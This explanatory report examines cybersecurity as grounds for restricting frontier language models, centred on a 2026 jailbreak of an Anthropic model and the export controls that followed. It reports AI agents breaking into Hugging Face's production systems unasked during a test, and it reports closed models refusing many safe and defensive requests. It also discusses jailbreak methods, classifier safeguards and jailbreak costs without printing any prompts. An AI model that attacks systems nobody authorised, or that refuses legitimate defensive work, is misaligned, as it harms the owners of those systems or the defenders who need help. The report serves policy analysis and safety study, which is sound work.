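# Cybersecurity as a reason to restrict frontier language models

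## What are software vulnerabilities, exploits and jailbreaks?

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data from people who have no right to use them. Much of the work is finding and fixing mistakes in software before attackers find them. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do some of this work, for attackers as well as defenders. In 2026 that ability became a reason to restrict frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. On June 9 of that year, the AI company Anthropic released one such model in two versions: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners doing defensive work. Three days later the US government put export controls on both, and Anthropic suspended access for all users, according to Anthropic's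 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Whether such measures make sense depends partly on the steps between a mistake in a program and a break-in. Log4Shell is a well-documented case that includes most of them.

### Log4Shell, from flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. Log4Shell was a vulnerability in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep a log of what happens inside them. Volunteers maintain Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and developers have built it into thousands of programs. The fullest account of the case is the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major incidents.

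In July 2013 an outside contributor proposed a feature that let Log4j look things up on a directory server while it wrote a log entry, and the project's volunteers accepted it. The feature worked as intended, but nobody had restricted who could trigger a lookup or which server it went to. Programs log many kinds of text that strangers send them, such as the name someone types into a login box. A stranger could therefore send text containing a lookup instruction that pointed to their own server, and the vulnerable machine would fetch code from there and run it.

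Nobody reported Log4Shell for more than eight years. Throughout that time it was a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix because its maintainers do not yet know of it. The Board concluded that a focused review in 2013 by someone who understood the feature's security implications could have caught the flaw, but the volunteers had no resources for one. Apache's developers told the Board that automated security testing would have missed it.

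On November 24, 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud emailed Apache a description of the flaw and a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the attack works. A proof of concept is a simple kind of exploit. An exploit is working code or a set of steps that uses a vulnerability to gain an effect, such as control of a machine. The engineer followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details only after they have had time to prepare a fix.

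The secret held for about two weeks. Apache writes its code in public, so anyone could see the proposed repairs from November 29 and download a test version from December 6. On December 9 a Chinese security firm, BoundaryX, posted a redacted screenshot of an exploit, and Twitter users were soon reporting attacks. Because BoundaryX's post analysed the test version, the Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked the flaw out from the fix, though it could not verify this. Apache rushed out the official fix, or patch, on December 10. (Strictly, Log4Shell stopped being a zero-day when the engineer's email arrived. Many people use the word more loosely, for any flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is out.)

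That day Apache also published the flaw's entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Analysts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave it 10.0, the maximum severity score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An attack was simple and could succeed without an account on the target or anyone there clicking on anything.

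These scores are less exact than they look. When Java4Shell, a flaw in Java itself, became public in November 2026, Oracle scored it 8.1 and Calif, the firm that had found it, scored it 9.2, each using a different version of CVSS, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps*. Most vulnerabilities, whatever their score, probably never hurt anyone. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) cites a count by the security firm VulnCheck that found 100,000 CVE entries published so far in 2026, of which 1,363, or about 1.4%, are known to have been exploited. The real share is presumably higher, since nobody sees every attack.

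The work needed to turn a vulnerability into an exploit also varies greatly. Log4Shell took roughly one line of text. Java4Shell lets an attacker overwrite 62 bytes of memory that should be out of reach, but the attacker can't choose what those bytes contain. Calif still used this to take control of a server, but as Hackaday explains, each target application needs its own custom setup. So a model that finds a vulnerability has not necessarily produced anything an attacker can use.

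### The long wait for the patch to reach everyone

A patch protects a system only after someone installs it. The patch delay is the time from when defenders discover a vulnerability to when its fix is installed on the systems at risk. For Log4Shell, the delay began on November 24, 2021, and some machines are still unpatched.

One technology company told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it saw a spike in scanning for vulnerable machines within two hours of publication, and five days after the disclosure the internet company Cloudflare was counting 400 attempted exploits a second. Some of this traffic came from researchers, whom defenders struggled to tell apart from criminals. Defenders first had to find out where they had Log4j, which was hard because it sat inside other products and Apache, like most makers of free software, keeps no list of its users. Installing an upgrade could also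 break a working system. Researchers then found more flaws in Log4j, and Apache had to issue three further upgrades. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" that would stay in systems for a decade or longer. Later figures support this to different degrees, depending on what is counted. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025, and that about 13% of those downloads still contained the flaw. In late 2023, the security firm Veracode scanned 38,278 applications that used Log4j and found 2.8% still exposed to Log4Shell, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Fifths of Log4j Apps Use Vulnerable Versions*. Downloaded copies do not all end up on internet-facing servers, and organisations that pay for scans are probably more careful than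 most, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many running systems are still vulnerable. Both firms also sell products that protect against this sort of risk. Attackers still target Log4Shell, which was among the ten most targeted vulnerabilities of 2025 in data from Cisco's security researchers, according to Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old* (2026).

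The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers had exploited Log4Shell less than many experts predicted. As of mid-2022, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that used the flaw. It added that no authoritative source tracks exploitation, so the finding rests on limited data.

Language models have since changed one part of this timetable. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, but working backwards from it to an exploit used to take skill and time. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, that language models have shortened this step so much that "zero patch-to-exploitation time is a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". (Her term "patch gap" means the time from a fix's release to its installation, which is only the last part of the patch delay.) This is a working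 assumption by experienced researchers, not a measurement, but they are acting on it. Project Zero used to give vendors 90 days to repair a flaw and then users another 30 to install the patch before it published the details. It has dropped the extra 30 days, and it will cut the 90 to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Vendors objected that a sudden switch would hand unfixed flaws to attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), and Project Zero phased the change in. For flaws its own models find, Anthropic is cutting its deadline to 30 days for serious ones and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

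### The stages of an intrusion

Exploiting a vulnerability is usually only one step of an attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reconstructed a whole intrusion at a federal agency that had left a server unpatched, and published the result as *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester*. The attackers got in in February 2022, two months after the patch. Security people divide an intrusion like this into stages, under varying names:

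1. Reconnaissance: the attacker finds out what software the target runs and which machines are open to the internet.
2. Entry: the attacker gains a foothold on one machine, which here meant using Log4Shell against the unpatched server.
3. Gaining privileges: the attacker acquires an administrator's powers, in this case by stealing passwords and creating a new administrator account for the whole network.
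4. Moving through the network: the attacker goes from the first machine to others, here as far as the server that manages everyone's accounts.
5. Reaching the goal: the attacker steals, extorts, spies or destroys, or, as here, installs software that mines cryptocurrency and leaves hidden connections for coming back.

Attackers don't always follow this order. These attackers installed the mining software immediately after entry and only then spread out. They relied on stolen passwords and tools that anyone can download, and at one point an antivirus program stopped them from taking more passwords. Even an attacker with an excellent exploit still has most of the work to do after getting in, so a defender who misses the patch can still catch the intruder later.

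### Models, agents and safeguards

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to an ordinary program that acts on its output. The model writes a command, the program runs it on a computer and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to write the next command. An agent looking for vulnerabilities might read some source code, write a test input, run it, get a crash report, and adjust the input, repeating this hundreds of times without a human stepping in. Researchers can test how far such an agent gets with an attack by putting it in a cyber range, a simulated computer network where an attack harms nobody.

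Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to keep a model from being misused. Anthropic describes several layers for Fable 5: training that makes the model decline dangerous requests, monitoring that looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, checks on who gets access, and classifiers. A classifier is a separate AI system that scans requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It sometimes blocks harmless requests and sometimes lets harmful ones through, and the developer has to choose which mistake to accept more of. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

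Choosing which requests to block is awkward because much of this field is dual use, meaning useful to both defenders and attackers. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories. It prohibits uses that help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. A high-risk group includes writing exploits and testing a network by breaking into it, which security professionals do every day with the owner's permission. The classifiers should block these too, because the text of a request does not prove who is asking. A low-risk group includes finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. The classifiers let some of these requests through and block many others. Benign work, such as debugging or installing patches, should pass. These are Anthropic's stated intentions, not measurements of what the classifiers do.

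Capability gain, also known as uplift, moves vulnerability-finding from the low-risk group to the high-risk one. It is how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the best tools otherwise available. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell. If someone had tricked a model into finding that flaw in December 2021, when, the example assumes, no other tool could find it, the gain would have been large. Getting the same answer from a model today gives zero gain, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

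A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class of behaviours. Jailbreaks also differ in which safeguard they defeat. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that talking the model out of its refusals leaves the separate classifiers in place. The company was defending its own product, but the technical distinction is sound. Anthropic concedes that making any model fully jailbreak-proof is probably impossible, and that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch. The industry has not agreed on how to score a jailbreak's severity, as CVSS does for software vulnerabilities.

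### Three meanings of "flaw", and five forms of restriction

News about AI and hacking often mentions "a cybersecurity flaw" without making clear whose it is. It may be a flaw that a model has found in a piece of software, like Log4Shell in the example above. The software's owner has to patch it, and the discovery is good news if a defender made it. It may be a flaw in the model's own safeguards, called a jailbreak, which the developer has to fix by improving a classifier or retraining the model. Or it may be a weakness in the developer's computer systems that lets an outsider use a model that isn't available to the public, or steal its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief with the parameters and enough hardware could run the model without any classifier or monitoring, so improving those safeguards would not help.

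These terms are easily confused because one event can involve two of them. The report that led to the export controls on Fable 5 described a jailbreak that produced a list of software vulnerabilities.

A restriction on a model can take several forms:

- Withholding: the developer does not release the model.
- Vetted access: the developer releases the model, or its less restricted version, only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.
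- Blocked requests: anyone may use the model, but classifiers stop certain uses.
- Export licence: the developer needs the government's permission to supply the model to foreigners.
- Recall: the developer withdraws a model that people are already using, which is impossible for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download and run.

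## Why was Claude Fable 5 taken offline in June 2026?

Claude Fable 5 came under three of these restrictions in four days. Some requests were blocked from its release on June 9, 2026, and an export licence requirement and a recall followed on June 12. A jailbreak found by Amazon researchers triggered the last two. Anthropic and the Trump administration disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and hardly anyone outside the companies and the government had read Amazon's report.

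### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, so anyone who removed all of Fable 5's would have a model at least as capable as Mythos 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. In April the company had judged a Mythos model too dangerous for public release. It let only a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government test it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer.

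With Fable 5, Anthropic tried to make the same model safe enough for everyone else. It doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before launch. It also started keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, though customers disliked this. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

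So the government had already seen the model. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an unnamed person close to Anthropic who said officials had even approved the release. That person is presumably sympathetic to the company.

Next came a report from Amazon, an odd company to set off a recall, since it has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Its researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Fortune (2026) found it unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic. In *Export Control for Fable and Mythos*, the blogger Tsai (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that conversations between Amazon's chief executive,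 Andy Jassy, and officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prompted the government's decision. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security and that it doesn't discuss those conversations.

At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times reprinted its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to supply either model to anyone abroad or to any foreigner, including those in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply, and HSF Kramer says it had 90 minutes to do so.

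### How a rule about nationality shut out everyone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls and can impose a new licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation needed for a new regulation. According to Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nobody had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model before.

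These rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". (Permanent residents don't count as foreigners.) Lutnick's order therefore covered not only a programmer in Berlin but also a German student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that those employees might have included some of the people needed to fix the problem. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could be sure of excluding foreigners only by cutting off everyone. It has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship.

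Commerce's authority to do this is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, lists the two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep goods away from military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is a poor fit because the order applied equally to Canadians.

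A more basic problem is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets text back, while the model's parameters stay on the company's servers. BIS said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which the industry still relies on, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS didn't already have it.

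The government's best reply is probably that access to a model allows distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers to copy some of its abilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument and finds it weak. Engineers can also work backwards, with much effort, from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules exempt finished programs from the deemed-export provision. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis at least plausible, partly because the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build hacking tools. But he wrote before the letter's text came out, and Lutnick had restricted the models rather than any particular kind of answer.

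Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### The government's case

In his letter, Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but he didn't explain what they would do with them or what had changed since June 9. The fuller explanation comes from David Sacks, who co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and had recently left his job as the White House's AI czar. On June 13 he posted what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside the government, so his account is well informed but second-hand.

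In the post that Tsai quotes, Sacks wrote that "Fable is Mythos with guardrails." If the guardrails fail, people who shouldn't have Mythos's capabilities get them. Anthropic had promoted Mythos as dangerous and asked the government to regulate it, so in his view the company couldn't call a flaw in the guardrails trivial. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had reported the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but "Dario refused." According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks added that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and would lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the flaw.

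Sacks is right that Fable 5's safety depended entirely on its safeguards. His argument proves too little only if the jailbreak left most of them working, and he gave no technical detail to rule that out.

The lawyer Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, offers a better defence that doesn't depend on how bad the jailbreak was. If officials think foreigners may be getting a dangerous capability, they stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. That is reasonable on a Friday afternoon when nobody knows how far a jailbreak goes. It is a less convincing reason to keep the models offline for another two weeks while experts examined the jailbreak.

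It isn't clear whether Amodei refused anything. Anthropic's June 12 statement does not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model. The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak, and that such a finding shouldn't lead to a recall. Perhaps both sides were describing the same conversation, in which officials demanded a fix and Anthropic replied that nothing important needed fixing.

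Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This has not been confirmed. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the Fable jailbreak, and that the company blocks access to its products from inside China. Outsiders had reached the restricted Mythos model in April using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware. If Semafor's report is true, it would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. But this concern would be about a weakness in Anthropic's access controls, which improving Fable 5's classifiers would not fix.

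Some critics suspected that the export order was retaliation for past disputes with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, said in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives. Commerce also did not restrict OpenAI's comparable security product, Daybreak. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to hold back a model too, which somewhat weakens the idea that it was targeting only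 Anthropic.

### Anthropic's case and its comparison test

Anthropic argued on June 12 that the jailbreak was narrow, that it had turned up a few simple, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company said that if the government recalled every model with a flaw of this size, no developer could release anything.

Anthropic then tested the claim. It wrote on June 30 that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Every model it tried could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, along with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

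If this is correct, an attacker would have gained nothing from the outputs in Amazon's report. But Anthropic tested its own product while negotiating to get it back on sale, and its post gives no prompts, numbers of attempts or success rates. The test also covered only the flaws that Amazon's researchers used. If those flaws were easy, weaker models would find them too, and the comparison wouldn't show what the same jailbreak could enable Fable 5 to do on a hard target, where its advantage over other models should appear. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the list of models doesn't establish that. Anthropic's account also changed slightly. Its June 12 statement mentions only finding vulnerabilities, and it first mentioned the exploit code on June 30.

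The main outside evidence is Katie Moussouris's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Moussouris runs the company Luta Security, sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and used to serve on the Cyber Safety Review Board. Anthropic gave her the research paper and asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. By her account, the researchers used open-source code whose flaws were already in the public CVE list and new code in which they had planted flaws, so the models were not finding zero-days in real software. Her account is much milder than the press reports Mayer Brown summarises, which said the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's unrestricted ability to find zero-days and write working exploits.

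Moussouris argued that the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work, and that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic chose her as a reader, which is a reason for some caution, but she has also criticized the company. After Fable 5 came back, she complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" were getting in defenders' way.

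More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter on June 14 asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, led the effort. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, and said that other models could do what the jailbreak had made Fable 5 do. They work with these models daily, so their general opinion deserves weight. They add little about the jailbreak itself, because Moussouris said her fellow signatories hadn't read the paper.

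In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos also said that the jailbreak didn't let anyone give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon didn't claim it did. He said only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. This supports Anthropic on the jailbreak, but it is hard to reconcile with the letter's claim that Mythos-class models are nothing special.

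Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original and improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That finding would be awkward for Commerce, which had treated the original safeguards as inadequate. However, CAISI's opinion is public only through Anthropic's account.

### How the models came back

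Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fortune reported that the partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and these partners from the licence requirement, but did not mention Fable 5.

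The version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the worry was about who could use the model, since the government knew who the partners were but not who the millions of Fable 5 users were. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier against Amazon's technique. By its own measurement this blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how many more. Moussouris seems to have been wrong in predicting that the behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed, but right that any attempt would weaken the model for defence.

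When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's own test, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the new classifier adds very little security if the jailbreak was as harmless as Anthropic claims. It adds more if the government was right to fear that the technique could be extended, because a weaker model then answers in place of one with Mythos's abilities.

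Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- Designated agencies get earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them before a broad release.
- Anthropic will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will show it reports on attackers before publishing them.
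- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks as well, together with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### The rules for later releases

On June 2, ten days before Lutnick sent his letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a voluntary procedure for handling such models. Developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days of review before they release it. The order focuses on advanced cyber capabilities and calls for benchmarks to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". It expressly creates no requirement for a licence or prior approval. HSF Kramer noted that, as of late June, the government had not published the procedures, standards or definitions.

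The export letter made it doubtful that government review of new models was really voluntary. Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and still had to take it offline, so a developer that declines a review has to consider that the government could impose a licence requirement overnight. On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared the partners' names with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted, DW reports.

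In July, the White House began carrying out one part of the June 2 order by launching Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse to check reported vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first, according to Moussouris. Gold Eagle deals with software flaws and does not settle when the government may block a model.

The two sides were closer on that question than the quarrel suggests. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Warner and Rozenshtein both want Congress to write such a procedure into law. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could act more quickly by publishing a technical threshold under an existing export category for new technologies, so that developers would know in advance what level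 of capability worries the government. Foreign customers have an interest in this too. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning.

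## When does a jailbreak justify restricting a model?

In June 2026 the US government put a model under export controls because of a single jailbreak. Researchers find jailbreaks in nearly every model, so a government that intends to act on some of them has to know which ones matter. The government also has to be clear that the jailbreak is its reason for acting, because other grounds for restricting a model require different evidence.

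### Four grounds for restriction

- Capability: the model can do things that are too dangerous to offer to everyone, whatever safeguards surround it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public on this ground. The relevant evidence is what the model can do with its safeguards off.
- Failed safeguards: the model is acceptable only as long as its safeguards hold, and someone shows that they don't. This was the main case against Fable 5.
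- Unauthorised action: the model, working as an agent, attacks systems that nobody told it to attack. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test, as Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, recount. No customer had asked for this, so checking customers' identities would not have prevented it.
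- Theft: someone may steal the model's parameters. The remedy is better security at the developer, and keeping customers out does little to help.

Some developers already recognise part of this division. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that some companies' safety frameworks treat deliberate misuse separately from unintentional harm. Its publisher, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

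Officials can have several of these reasons at once, as the White House may have in June if it did suspect that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

### From a failed safeguard to a restriction

A jailbreak by itself proves only that a safeguard failed. Someone who wants to restrict the model because of it needs six premises:

1. The model behind the safeguards is dangerous.
2. The jailbreak reaches that danger.
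3. Attackers can obtain the jailbreak and use it.
4. Nothing else available gives them as much.
5. The developer can't fix the jailbreak faster than attackers use it.
6. The restriction costs less than the harm it prevents.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk by splitting that claim into narrower ones, with evidence for each. The opposite argument, for restricting a model, can be split the same way, which makes it easier to see where two sides disagree. Anthropic and the administration both thought the unrestricted model was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether Amazon's jailbreak gave access to its dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also said that other models could do what the jailbroken model did.

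Many jailbreaks don't unlock anything dangerous. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. It rated every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor.

The usual way of counting successful jailbreaks is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) had a group of small models generate 225 attacks each on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks were attempts to get explosives instructions, a phishing email or help with breaking into a computer. An automated judge counted 40% of the attacks on Claude as successes, but one of the researchers read those answers and found no usable harmful content. The judge had often counted a neatly structured refusal as compliance. For GPT-4o, the judge's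 figure was 60.9% and the human reader's was 45.8%. Only one person read the answers, once each, and automated graders with a stricter rubric put Claude's rate between about 2% and 12% rather than at zero, though they ranked the two models in the same order. A regulator that used the first judge's figures and rejected any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both models and missed most of the difference between them.

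Some models are harder to jailbreak than others. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models and estimated the cost of finding a working universal jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports costs of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost above $14,200. That is still cheap for a foreign intelligence service. FAR.AI describes its attacks as basic, so the figure is a poor guide to what a determined expert would need to spend.

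If Fable 5 refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can also try another model. Saebo and colleagues tested ten models on tasks built from known vulnerabilities. The three open-weight models seldom refused anything. In the tasks the researchers could check, these models succeeded at 59% to 64% of the requests classed as risky, such as writing a working exploit. An attacker therefore has a fairly good fallback for known flaws. The researchers did not test how well these models exploit flaws that nobody has described yet.

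Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Anthropic had already announced on June 30 that it would take reports about Fable 5 through HackerOne, a website where researchers report flaws for rewards, and that a team would watch its main channels around the clock. This helps when honest people find a jailbreak, but a criminal who finds one will keep quiet, and the developer can start on a fix only after noticing the misuse.

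Restricting a model can also hinder defenders. Five of the seven closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. When Hugging Face was responding to the July break-in, frontier models refused to help with critical defensive work, so the company switched to open-weight models.

### The argument as a formula

Most of these premises fit into one multiplication:

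harm averted = n × b × (s₁ − s₀) × L

Here n is the number of attackers who would try while the restriction is in force, and b is the share of them who can get the jailbreak and use it. Their chance of success is s₁ with the jailbroken model and s₀ with the next best tool, and L is the average loss from one successful attack. A quick fix lowers n, because fewer attackers can try before the jailbreak stops working. The result has to be compared with the cost of the restriction, which the formula leaves out.

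In an invented example, 5% of 1,000 attackers can use the jailbreak, each successful attack causes a $2 million loss, and the next best tool gives an attacker a 3% chance of success. If the model raises that chance to 4%, the 50 attackers who can use the jailbreak get half an extra success between them on average, and restricting the model averts $1 million of harm. If the model raises it to 30%, they get 13.5 extra successes on average, and the restriction averts $27 million.

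The prompt could be identical in the two cases, and equally easy to copy. Whether a restriction is justified depends on how much better the model is than the attacker's other tools. With these figures, each extra percentage point in attackers' chance of success adds $1 million in expected losses, so a restriction that costs the model's users $10 million is justified only if the model raises that chance by more than ten points over those other tools.

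Nobody knows the real values, though some data exists on the number of attackers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. But one person can open several accounts, and the figure covers only one developer and excludes anyone who wasn't detected.

The most important fact about cyberattacks is that a few of them can do enormous damage, and an average loss doesn't show this. An average of $2 million per successful attack could mean that every success costs $2 million, or that 999 in 1,000 cost nothing and the other one costs $2 billion. The expected harm from 13.5 extra successes is $27 million either way, but in the second case there is about a 1.3% chance of a $2 billion disaster and otherwise no loss. A government might reasonably pay much more than $27 million to avoid that risk. It would also learn very little from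 a year without a disaster, because that is by far the most likely outcome even if the danger is real.

The formula also treats its terms as independent of the model, when they probably depend on it. A model that lets attackers into better-defended targets raises both the chance of success and the loss per success. One that works cheaply and unattended lets each attacker try more often and may attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. Successes can also come in clusters, because a single exploit for widely used software works against thousands of organisations at once, as Log4Shell did.

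### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of its scale for rating jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The score drops if much of the output is wrong and an expert has to pick out the useful parts.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
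- Ease of weaponization: how little work it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack. This axis counts skill with language models, while capability gain counts skill with hacking.
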